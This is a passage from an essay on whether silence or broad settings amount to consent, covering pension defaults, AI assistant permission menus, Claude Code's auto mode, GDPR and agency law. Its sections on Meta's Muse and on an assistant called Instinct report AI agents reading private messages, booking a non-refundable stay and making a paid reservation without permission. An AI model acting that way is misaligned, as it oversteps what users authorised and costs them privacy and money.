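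Three months after starting work, 69% of employees who had received the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. Those who had to call took 30 months to reach the level that the form group had reached in three. By 42 months the gap had shrunk to 5 points. The two systems also differed in other ways. Under the old system, which used the form, people who missed the first month had to wait until January, which may have hurried some of them. But if that wait explained the whole gap, the gap would have closed within a year.

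Many employees who didn't call, then, were only putting off the decision. They had a preference and stated it when they were given the form. The form doesn't seem to have rushed them into careless answers either, since the rates they chose were close to those that similar employees reached after thirty months and, if anything, varied less. The Australian donors in the previous section likewise answered questions that came up during enrolment and mostly ignored an optional page.

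Forcing people to choose takes up their time, possibly at a bad moment, and some would rather leave the matter to somebody who understands it. In a model Carroll and colleagues built to weigh these drawbacks, a default does better when most people would be best off with the same option, or when they know too little to choose well. An active choice does better when people's needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate. In an early draft of the study, Choi, Laibson and colleagues called active choice "a neutral middle ground". That slightly overstates its neutrality, because an active choice usually still has a default for people who don't respond. Here, the company left the 5% who never returned the form out of the plan.

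### Agreeing early and refusing later

Automatic escalation in pensions closely resembles standing consent. An employee's contribution rises every year unless she opts out, so her silence now covers future increases. Early research put acceptance at about 85%. But it mostly counted people who had opted out before the first increase was due, and couldn't measure what employees did when that increase took effect.

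In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found that in 21 retirement plans with automatic escalation, only 43% of employees had their contribution rate rise on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance was higher, around 60%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample. If so, acceptance may have been higher in the Vanguard plans because employees were less aware of the increases, not because more of them agreed.

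The same study also found smaller benefits from automatic saving as a whole than earlier research had. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced such policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. The early papers' method showed the policies raising saving by 2.6% of income, but the increase was 0.6% once Choi and colleagues counted what happened over time. People outside the automatic schemes gradually raised their own contributions, while some people in them declined the escalation or left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's share. People also took 42% of the money out in cash when they left a job. Several of these economists had pioneered the earlier research, and NBC San Diego reports that they still regard the effects as positive.

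These findings are mixed evidence about consent. If employees join and increase their contributions anyway, many of the silent 49 in Madrian and Shea's company probably did want to save, and the default only got them started sooner. The withdrawals give more reason for doubt. Leaving a job is one of the few times a saver has to do something about the account, and many empty it. They may still have agreed to save, since somebody between jobs may need the money, and American employers may close very small accounts unless the owner gives instructions. But the employer could learn little from years of uninterrupted contributions about what these people would do when they had to decide.

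### What the defence of defaults defends

The best-known defenders of defaults are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They call their position "libertarian paternalism", which means influencing what people do without taking options away. They argue that some default is unavoidable. If employees don't say whether they want to join a retirement plan, their employer still has to enroll them or leave them out, and either choice affects how much they have at retirement. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the employer may as well choose the option that makes most of them better off, provided that anyone who disagrees can get out easily.

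This is a good argument about which default to choose, but it doesn't show that the people who stay have agreed. In a sense, it relies on their not having agreed. If silence always expressed a wish, a new default would change nobody's savings, and there would be no point in choosing it carefully. The pension default is justified because it is probably good for people and easy to opt out of. Enoch says consent protects two values, having the life one wants and having the last word. A well-chosen default may give a person the first, but she has the second only if she opts out.

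Critics reply that easy exits do less than the defence assumes. The Afghan employees could opt out by text message, yet the default still changed what 40 in every 100 of them did. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes an even starker case. The company set the default at 12%, although the plan's terms changed at that rate so that almost anyone with ordinary preferences would do better either below or above it. Employees who stayed at 12% were therefore unlikely to have done so because they had compared the options and liked it best.

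A default can also hurt people who would have done better without it. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) points to a passage in the published version of Madrian and Shea's article about simulations in which automatic enrolment might lower total 401(k) savings after only a few years, because people who would have chosen to contribute 6% stayed at the default 3%.

Whoever sets a default may also have a stake in it. The company Madrian and Shea studied added 50 cents to each dollar that longer-serving employees contributed, up to 6% of their pay. It therefore paid 3% of salary to match an employee who contributed 6%, but only 1.5% to match one at the 3% default. Nothing suggests that the company chose the default to save money, and enrolling more people raised its matching costs. But employees who took the 3% as advice were taking it from a party with money at stake. The two sides' interests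 needn't conflict. Fadlon, Laird and Nielsen, in *Do Employer Pension Contributions Reflect Employee Preferences?*, found that when Denmark cut the subsidy for one kind of pension account, employers promptly paid less into those accounts, and cut more where more of their staff were affected. A default set by somebody who follows what people want may serve them well even if they never look at it. Even so, European data protection law doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent.

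### From a pension to an assistant

Pensions are close to the best case for treating silence as agreement. The default covers a single act that the employee can know in advance, which is putting the same percentage of her pay into the same fund every payday. The money builds up slowly. At a contribution rate of 3%, someone who takes three months to notice has moved 3% of three months' pay. She can stop at any time, although an American who takes the money out early pays income tax and usually a 10% penalty. Contributing is usually in her interest, because it brings a tax advantage and often an employer's contribution. If the employer has misread her silence, the mistake is small and she can correct most of it.

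Suppose Priya had never opened the menu, and the company had made "Allow low-risk actions" the default. Of her six actions, only moving the reminder and drafting the reply would be at least as easy to put right as a pension contribution. The default would also cover actions nobody has thought of yet, and some would affect other people, such as her dinner host, who had no chance to opt out.

A pension saver also sees the same act repeated, whereas an assistant's actions vary. After a year of payslips, the saver's silence means a bit more than it did in the first month, because she has at least had the chance to find out what she is putting up with. Priya may watch her assistant move fifty reminders without a mistake and still learn nothing about how it answers invitations, so her continued silence is decent evidence only that she accepts how it handles reminders.

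If "Always ask" were the default and Priya left it alone, her silence would be just as hard to interpret. She might want the questions, or she might be clicking through them and meaning to change the setting one day. So we can't conclude that users prefer "Always ask." The reason to make it the default is that it leaves more of the decisions with Priya, who has a right to make them.

Carroll and colleagues' conditions suggest which settings should have a default and which should require a choice. Nearly everyone wants clashing reminders moved, so a default is enough. Users differ widely over whether software should answer their friends or read their bank statements, and few will get round to the settings on their own, so these are good subjects for a required question during setup. For technical matters that most users can't judge, such as which websites an assistant may safely contact, a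 default chosen by experts is likely to be better than a forced guess.

### Claude Code's new default

In August 2026 Anthropic changed a default of this kind in Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Under the old default, Claude Code asked for approval before writing any file or running any shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, called this setting "a safe default" and introduced an alternative, auto mode, in which an automatic check reviews each action in the user's place, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones.

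Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) made that alternative the starting point for new sessions from 14 August on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The company treated its users differently according to what they had done before:

- It switched people who had never set a default mode, after showing them a notice in the product.
- It said that people who had set a different default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to change.
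- It left alone anyone with a pinned default, and teams whose administrator had fixed one.
- Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through the programming interface or another company's cloud, kept auto mode as an option they had to turn on. Anthropic planned to change their default too, in the following month, once administrators had had time to review it.

Anthropic sensibly asked users who had chosen a setting, or left their setting alone, and informed those who hadn't chosen one. However, the users it switched are the ones whose silence is hardest to interpret. They had approval prompts until August, and most will presumably now stay in auto mode, but staying with a default doesn't show that they want it.

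Anthropic has better evidence than silence, because many users had taken active steps to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Because these people chose to depart from a default, their choices do show that they wanted fewer interruptions. They don't show that the other 38% wanted the same, or that a person who stopped the prompts in one familiar project would want an automatic reviewer in every project.

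The new default even overrides some active choices. Auto mode sets aside any rule so broad that it would let arbitrary code run, such as permission for everything written in Python. A user who wrote such a rule but never set a default mode now gets more checking than she asked for. Anthropic doesn't edit her settings, and the rule applies again as soon as she changes mode. Few people will mind getting more checking than they expected as much as getting less, but leaving the default mode alone has still overridden a rule she wrote.

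Users and Anthropic both seem to gain from the change. Users get longer stretches of uninterrupted work, and Anthropic reports that in its tests, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic gets a product that customers can leave running for hours. It also stopped charging these subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses, so the new default doesn't add a fee.

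This case is closer to the pension than Priya's is. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, and one keyboard shortcut brings the prompts back. A user who reads the notice, understands it and carries on meets most of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic itself takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. People who don't read a prompt about a command that is about to run on their own computer may not read a notice about settings either.

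On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The tests it had published were about Claude Code, but the apps also serve people who don't write code and whose errands are more like Priya's. An automatic check may well stop an assistant from sending her bank details to a stranger, but it is less clear how the check would account for her preference for answering her friends herself. Asking her once during setup whether the assistant may reply to invitations would take about five seconds.

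## What does consent law require of a broad permission?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018, and Britain kept nearly the same text after leaving. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The menus in most assistants would probably not obtain consent that meets this definition.

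Suppose Priya moves to Dublin and keeps her assistant on "Allow low-risk actions". The GDPR governs what the company behind the assistant does with data about her, while the law of agents determines whether she has accepted a dinner invitation or bought insurance. But all six of the assistant's tasks require using data about her, so the company needs a legal ground, such as consent, for each one.

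### Four conditions for a yes

Consent is unambiguous only if the person does something to give it. Recital 32, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. The EU's Court of Justice explained why in *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online lottery. The entry page had an already ticked box for accepting cookies that would track the player's browsing. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because a player might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies either.

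The pension figures support the court's view, since many employees who kept a default apparently had no opinion about it. Recital 32 counts choosing technical settings as a clear action, so Priya's click passes this test, but someone who never opened the menu has not consented to anything on it.

Priya's consent is freely given only if she can refuse without suffering for it. Article 7(4) specifically addresses companies that make a service depend on a use of data the service doesn't need. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users let it collect their location for advertising. Editing a photo requires neither location data nor advertising, so the users' agreement is not free. By the same reasoning, the company may require access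 to Priya's calendar in order to tidy it, but may not also require her to let it use her emails for advertising.

Making refusal tedious can also invalidate consent. In *Orange Romania* (2020), a mobile phone company kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on a contract clause saying they had agreed. Sales staff had ticked the consent box themselves, and customers who objected had to put their refusal in writing on an extra form. The court ruled that the company had to prove consent and that contracts signed this way could not do so. An assistant that offers broad access in one tap but hides the stricter settings three screens down could face a similar complaint.

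The third condition, that consent be specific, is the hardest for a broad permission to meet. The Board reads it as requiring a stated purpose, with a separate choice for each purpose. This is meant to prevent "function creep", in which a company gradually finds new uses for data after people have agreed to the first. Permission for "low-risk actions" would probably fail because it states a level of risk, not a purpose. Permission "to help you with everyday life" would probably fail too.

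But the law doesn't require an assistant to ask before every act. "Read my bank transactions to find subscriptions I no longer use" is specific enough to cover a year of reading, because the purpose stays the same. Consent for research can be slightly broader, since another recital lets people consent to whole areas of science.

For Priya's consent to be informed, she must at least know who will use her data, which data they will use and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. A company can't meet this condition by sending her forty paragraphs or asking her forty times a day. The Board recognises that people who face too many requests stop reading them, and it expects companies to find a remedy.

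### When the yes has to be explicit

Article 9 bans the use of certain kinds of data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The ban covers data about health, religious beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership, and sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The exception most available to a consumer app is explicit consent, which means the person expressly states her agreement. The Board would accept a screen with yes and no boxes beside "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data", but not "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which only records that she knows about the processing.

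An assistant can come across data about religion or health without looking for it. For example, a dinner invitation may be for a meal to break the Ramadan fast, or may ask whether Priya still avoids gluten because of her coeliac disease. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that incidental processing of such data still needs both an ordinary legal ground and an Article 9 exception.

### Permission that isn't consent

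Consent is only one of the six legal grounds for processing personal data in Article 6 of the GDPR. Two of the others matter to a company that sells assistants, and if the company relies on either, the "permission" in its menu need not be consent in the legal sense.

| Ground | What the company has to show | What Priya can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A yes that meets all four conditions | Withdraw it |
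| Contract | It could not provide the service she signed up for without using the data | Stop using the service |
| Legitimate interests | It has a lawful aim, needs the data for it, and her interests don't outweigh it | Object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons |

The Court of Justice reads the contract ground narrowly. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the use of data must be objectively indispensable to a main purpose of the contract. It is not enough for the use to be helpful or mentioned in the terms. The legitimate interests ground is more flexible. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that it can sometimes justify developing and using AI models, giving a conversational assistant as an example. Whether it does depends largely on what people would reasonably expect.

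If the assistant runs on Priya's own phone or laptop, the ePrivacy Directive matters too. This older law, also at issue in *Planet49*, requires consent before anyone reads information stored on her device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service she has explicitly requested. The company could say she requested an assistant that looks for things to do. A regulator might answer that she didn't request this particular search, and it isn't clear who would win.

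For action 3, accepting the dinner invitation, the company has a fair case under the contract ground. If it sold Priya a service that answers her mail, it can't provide that service without reading the invitation and writing a reply. It then needs no consent under Article 6, provided the message contains nothing sensitive. But a legal basis for processing the invitation doesn't give the assistant authority to accept it for Priya.

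Action 6, reading the bank transactions, is harder to justify. The contract ground probably covers it if Priya turned on a feature that finds unused subscriptions. If she only connected her account, the search is useful but hardly indispensable. Either way, her transactions include payments to a clinic and a church, and Article 9 has no exception for contracts or legitimate interests. In the 2023 case, the court held that when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under Article 9's ban.

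The company could argue that a payment to a pharmacy may be for shampoo and reveals nothing about anyone's health, which is true of some entries. Limiting the software to payments that recur every month would be a real improvement, but it would still include a monthly gift to a church, which looks like a subscription. The permission "Allow low-risk actions" mentions neither health nor religion, so the safer course is to ask Priya once, in a sentence that mentions both, whether the assistant may read her transactions for this purpose.

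### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on its early thinking about AI agents in January 2026. The new risks it lists include companies defining purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, and the concentration of personal information that a personal assistant needs. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the ICO did not intend the report as formal guidance.

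Two of the ICO's suggestions apply directly to Priya's menu. It suggests that companies define a purpose for each stage of processing and avoid statements that try to cover every conceivable use. It also suggests that they consider requiring a person's approval *before* an agent accesses personal information. ChatGPT's menu does the reverse, since reading is the first thing it lets the agent do without asking. The ICO also doubts that explicit consent will work for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as being able to use the system without giving it access to sensitive data. And it thinks that leaving users to govern their own agents won't always be workable, which would put more of the burden on suppliers.

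The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, has gone further and issued guidance. The guidance followed a joint call for views on agents late in 2025 by four regulators, including the CMA and the ICO, according to the law firm TLT. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another firm built the agent. The business must make sure the agent properly obtains any consent that consumer law requires, and breaking that law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA wrote mainly for businesses whose agents handle refunds or customer queries. A company that sells assistants also owes its customers fair treatment, but none of the CMA's examples is about an agent that works for the customer and spends her money.

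In the EU, it can be hard to work out which company has to prove that Priya consented, because her assistant may combine one firm's model with another's plugin and a third's mailbox. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts and has a co-author from the Dutch data protection authority. It concludes that the duties already exist, but that lawmakers assigned them to roles that don't neatly fit such a chain of companies. It also describes a paradox in record-keeping, because a company needs detailed logs to show who approved what, but the logs themselves contain intimate information. For example, a record that Priya let her assistant read an email from her clinic reveals that she attends one.

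### One signal for every website

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state their privacy choices once, in software. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, a browser or similar program would send a machine-readable signal of consent or refusal, and websites would have to respect it. If a visitor declined a site's request, the site could not ask again for the same purpose for six months. The Commission exempted media companies, many of which depend on advertising.

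The European Parliament and the EU's member states have to agree on a text before any of this becomes law. The Commission's draft would then give websites two years to comply and makers of large browsers four years, so the signals are unlikely to affect many people before the end of the decade.

Such a signal would be a standing rule, and it would work better for refusing than for consenting. A person can refuse all advertising trackers without knowing who runs them, and the GDPR doesn't require a refusal to be specific. General consent would have the same defect as "Allow low-risk actions", because she would agree to companies and purposes she hadn't heard of. An assistant that sends the signals for its user could carry out her refusals quite safely, but would need more from her before it agreed to anything.

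### Notice and deception in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires a legal ground for using personal data. A company usually publishes a notice of what it does with the data, and people who keep using the product do so on the company's terms. The main federal check is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

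Regulators can challenge a broad permission even when the user has agreed to it. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that would follow their "online browsing". The software also recorded the contents of their shopping baskets, online bank statements and prescription records. Sears had disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC considered that inadequate, and Sears settled the case.

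State laws are closer to Europe's. California's privacy statute defines consent in almost the same words as the GDPR and adds that accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. But it mostly lets companies collect data until a person opts out, so its definition of consent matters less often than the GDPR's.

Under the American approach, much depends on what the company has promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) tells users that each person "decides how much access it gets". According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, which is more control than ChatGPT's four levels offer. If the product doesn't work as described, a regulator would hold the description against Meta.

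### The dispute over Muse and private messages

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 for adults in the United States only, SecurityWeek reported. Within weeks, Jason Aten, a technology columnist at *Inc* magazine, accused Muse of reading his texts. Aten had been discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also flagged a message from his editor. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as saying that he never gave Muse permission and remembered explicitly choosing not to.

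Meta rejected this. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said that Muse can read a user's messages only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens the whole machine to an app, and a Messages connector in Muse. Users can revoke that access at any time. *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Aten said he had not enabled Full Disk Access.

Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing. Aten also wrote that he had declined to connect Messages and later found the connector switched on, and a follow-up article seemed to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the episode and concluded that if Muse did upload the message database, Aten must have granted the access at some point. That seems likely, since macOS protects the database,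 but it doesn't explain how the connector came to be on.

If Meta relied on consent under the GDPR, it would have to produce a record of Aten's choice and of what the screen had shown him, so his memory would matter less. Even if Full Disk Access and the Messages connector were both on, that might not be enough to show consent. Full Disk Access exists largely for programs such as backup tools, and granting it doesn't specify what the data may be used for. Turning on the Messages connector is more informative, but somebody might do so to ask questions about old texts, without expecting the software to read new ones and propose articles.

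Apple responded on 2 October that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail and messages without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". Apple is imposing something like the European standard on apps for American users, though Heer worries that Apple's own assistant, Siri, will be exempt from the restrictions.

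In November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta staff described Muse doing things they had not expected. One employee had received a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and was sure she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Reuters, working with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone and on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

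*Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports Meta's reply that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm twice. Meta also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which may explain why a colleague found the permission already on. Even so, if Meta's employees can't tell what they have agreed to, its customers are unlikely to do better.

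Muse probably invented some of the messages. One employee received two bank balances while chatting with Muse about weather for fishing. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said Muse seemed to be hallucinating in response to built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions. Ma treats the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations, while Constantin reports that Reuters could not establish whether users were seeing invented data or other people's. An invented balance exposes no one's data, but it makes consent harder to manage because the user can no longer tell from the assistant's messages what it has been reading.

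### The friends and relatives in the messages

Priya's sister had not agreed to anything. Under Article 4(11), a person consents to the use of data about herself, so Priya can't consent for her sister, no matter how many permissions she grants.

OpenAI's Messages plugin for the Mac raises the same problem in a milder form. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the person who installs the plugin has to approve the access, but nobody else in the conversations does. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and keeps the content on the computer by default. The security expert Paul Walsh still compares the plugin to spyware, because the people he texts would never know it was there. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks that word is "a little too strong", since the feature is off until the user grants access,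 but he agrees that the risk is significant.

People have long shared letters and texts with friends, and email companies have long stored messages from people who never signed up with them. The GDPR allows for both. It doesn't apply to what Priya does with her sister's texts for purely personal reasons, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the software. If the company decides for itself how to use the texts, it needs its own legal basis for processing the sister's data, most likely legitimate interests.

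Whether that ground holds depends on what the company does. Reading the sister's message to remind Priya to reply is close to what the sister wanted when she sent it, but keeping a profile of her or training a model on her words is not. Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. Those interactions may well quote somebody else. The Board's guidance on payment services makes a similar distinction for people who appear in a bank record only because the account holder paid them. A company may use these people's data to serve the account holder, within what these people would reasonably expect, but generally not for other purposes. This would cover the friend whose loan shows up when Priya's assistant looks for subscriptions.

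If the sister writes about her depression, legitimate interests are no longer enough, and the company would need an Article 9 exception. She hasn't given explicit consent, and sending a private text doesn't make the information public. Applied strictly, the law seems to forbid much of what assistants do with ordinary family messages. The company might answer that it acts only on Priya's instructions, as an email provider does. This is more convincing when Priya asks for a summary than when the software searches her messages without being asked.

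American law protects the sister less. She never saw a notice, so it is hard to say she was deceived by one. She also can't opt out, a complaint Krištopaitytė (2026) makes about Muse in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*. When Meta let people generate AI images from public Instagram users' photos by default in July 2026, those users could at least opt out, and Meta withdrew the feature three days after launch, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

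Until the law is clearer, what happens to the sister's texts depends mostly on Priya and on how the company builds the product. Priya can connect her calendar but not her messages. The company can have the app read only the conversation Priya selects, keep it on her device, and delete what the sister said after the reminder is sent. The sister can ask Priya not to connect the app, but only if someone tells her about it.

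## How is it decided whether a general permission covers a particular act?

Data protection law doesn't settle whether Priya's assistant may accept the dinner invitation for her, but courts have long dealt with the same question about people who act for others. Suppose a landowner going abroad tells her estate manager to look after the place, he sells some timber, and she says she never agreed to that. Judges developed agency law to settle such disputes. It calls the person who gives the authority the principal and the person who acts on it the agent.

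American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of these rules that is persuasive but not binding. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains its main provisions.

### What the agent may reasonably believe

An agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way, and his belief accords with what she has conveyed to him by words or conduct. If nothing she has conveyed suggests that she wants a purchase, he lacks actual authority to make it, even if he is sure it would do her good.

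An assistant can't treat everything it reads as permission. If Priya writes to a friend that she loves dinner parties, she isn't telling her assistant anything, so the email doesn't authorize the assistant to accept invitations. The assistant can only use the email to help interpret what Priya has told it.

Authority also extends to acts that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of an online law textbook, gives examples. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the sender's account. An auctioneer may accept bids. Adam, whom Paul hires to buy first-edition gaming books, may sign a purchase contract for them. But suppose the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high and adds a clause that sends any claim over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam then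 has no authority to sign, because giving up Paul's right to a trial has nothing to do with buying books.

The bullying clause is based on a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*. A lawyer who handled a client's taxes and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to sign it. Assistants will face this problem constantly, because almost every online purchase comes with terms that have little to do with the thing on sale. If Priya's assistant may renew her insurance, it may presumably accept the usual terms, but it is much less clear that it may accept a new policy with double the excess.

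People also disagree about where a task ends. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts a *Forbes* report about an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. People often book a table after finding one, but finding one doesn't require booking it, so the booking was not incidental to his request.

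When the principal's words are ambiguous, the agent must follow the meaning he knows she intends. If he doesn't know what she intends, he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, considering the context and his duty of loyalty to her. This resembles the evidence test that philosophers have proposed for the scope of consent, except that the duty of loyalty also forbids the agent to choose the reading that benefits him more.

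The rule is stricter still when the agent has a conflict of interest. The principal can agree in advance to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent discloses the material facts and her consent covers either a specific act or acts "of a specified type" that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Suppose the company behind Priya's assistant earned a commission from one insurer. If the company owed her an agent's duties, "Allow low-risk actions" would not permit the assistant to favour that insurer, even for a cheap policy.

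Under the Restatement, authority can also end without being revoked, if circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. For example, Priya might tell her assistant in March to renew her car insurance every autumn, and then sell the car in August. A human agent who hadn't heard about the sale could still reasonably renew. An assistant that reads her mail has probably seen the buyer's receipt, so it would be harder to justify renewing. An assistant with access to more information should be expected to notice more of these changes.

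### What other people may rely on

Suppose Priya has told her assistant never to agree to repairs, but it emails the plumber from her address and accepts a $600 quote. The plumber can't see her instruction. If the assistant were a human agent, he could rely on apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone is acting for the principal because of something the principal said or did. Priya connected the assistant to her own email account, which makes its messages look like hers, so the plumber would have a good argument that she must honor the accepted quote.

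An act can therefore bind the principal and still be overreach. A human agent who exceeded his authority would have broken a duty to Priya, and she could make him pay for the loss. She can't sue her AI assistant, so she would have to claim against the company that supplies it, and the company's terms of service may limit what she can recover.

Priya might also decide that $600 is a fair price. She can then ratify the act, which means approving it after the agent has done it without authority. Ratification gives the act the same legal effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Priya can ratify by saying so, or by behaving in a way that reasonably implies approval, such as letting the plumber begin. She must know the important facts, and she can't ratify only the parts of the transaction she likes.

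Ratification settles Priya's obligations to the plumber, but the assistant still overreached when it accepted the quote. Her approval can also affect later decisions. If she has seen and approved three such repairs, a reasonable agent may start to infer that she wants similar quotes accepted. Her silence after reports she never opened doesn't support that inference.

### Software is not an agent in law

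None of these rules applies directly to Priya's assistant. Agency is a relationship between persons who have both agreed to it, and software is neither a legal person nor able to agree to anything. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it acts as an intermediary. The law generally treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

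This can leave the user worse off than if she had hired a person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. If the law treats the assistant as a tool, like a telephone, and its messages as Priya's own, she can't easily tell a shop that it lacked authority.

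The Act's rule about errors mostly protects the other side. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also promptly report the mistake, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. So if the plumber mistypes a price when negotiating with Priya's assistant, he may be able to cancel the deal. If her assistant orders eleven kettles instead of one, the rule probably doesn't help her, because she didn't make the mistake herself while dealing with the shop's software.

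Legal scholars nevertheless find agency law useful as an analogy. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may hand some of the work to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with these questions for human agents, and Kolt uses it to identify three problems with AI agents: they may know things their users don't, they have discretion, and they may not be loyal.

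Riedl and Desai (2025) draw a closer parallel between computer science and law in *AI Agents and the Law*. Computer scientists know that nobody can specify an objective completely, so they try to build systems that act on what people want, not only on what they literally asked for. Lawyers deal with the same gap through implied authority. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have much less to say about loyalty, disclosure and the outsiders who deal with an agent, all of which are central to agency law.

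Kolt thinks the analogy is weaker on how to make agents behave. The usual methods are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may fail with software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no person could match. A human agent who is unsure whether he may sign something also has a reason to ask first, because he worries about his job and reputation, but an assistant has a similar reason only if its developers have built one in.

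Agency law can therefore help decide what Priya permitted, but not who should pay when her assistant exceeds that permission. Legislators have begun to address the second question separately. Vogel notes that companies in California can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

### Powers that need express words

A reasonable-person test works badly when a mistake would be large and the principal isn't watching. Lawmakers and regulators have replaced the test with fixed rules in some of these cases.

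A power of attorney is a document that lets one person manage another's affairs, often after the other has become too ill to do so. Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which a principal can give her agent authority "to do all acts that a principal could do". Despite that wording, the agent still can't do any of the following unless the document expressly allows it:

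- make gifts of her property;
- create, change or end a trust she set up during her life;
- change who inherits an account or receives a benefit when she dies;
- pass the authority on to somebody else;
- give up certain rights of hers, such as survivor benefits under a pension.

The Act's standard form lists these powers separately, with a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who gets it at her death. She must initial each one she wants to grant. Even an express power to make gifts is limited by default to the amount that federal law lets a person give each recipient per year without using any of her lifetime tax allowance ($19,000 in 2026).

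The rule sometimes prevents what people want. A grandmother who has always paid her grandchildren's tuition may sign a general power of attorney and assume that the payments can continue. But an agent who wrongly withholds gifts does less damage than one who wrongly gives away the house. The principal can also avoid the problem by initialing the form once, so nobody has to ask her about each gift.

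Under the Act, an agent with general authority over "insurance and annuities" may renew a policy or buy a new one, even if the document mentions neither. The Act requires express words for acts that give away the principal's property or rights, or undo arrangements she has made for other people, but not for every expensive act.

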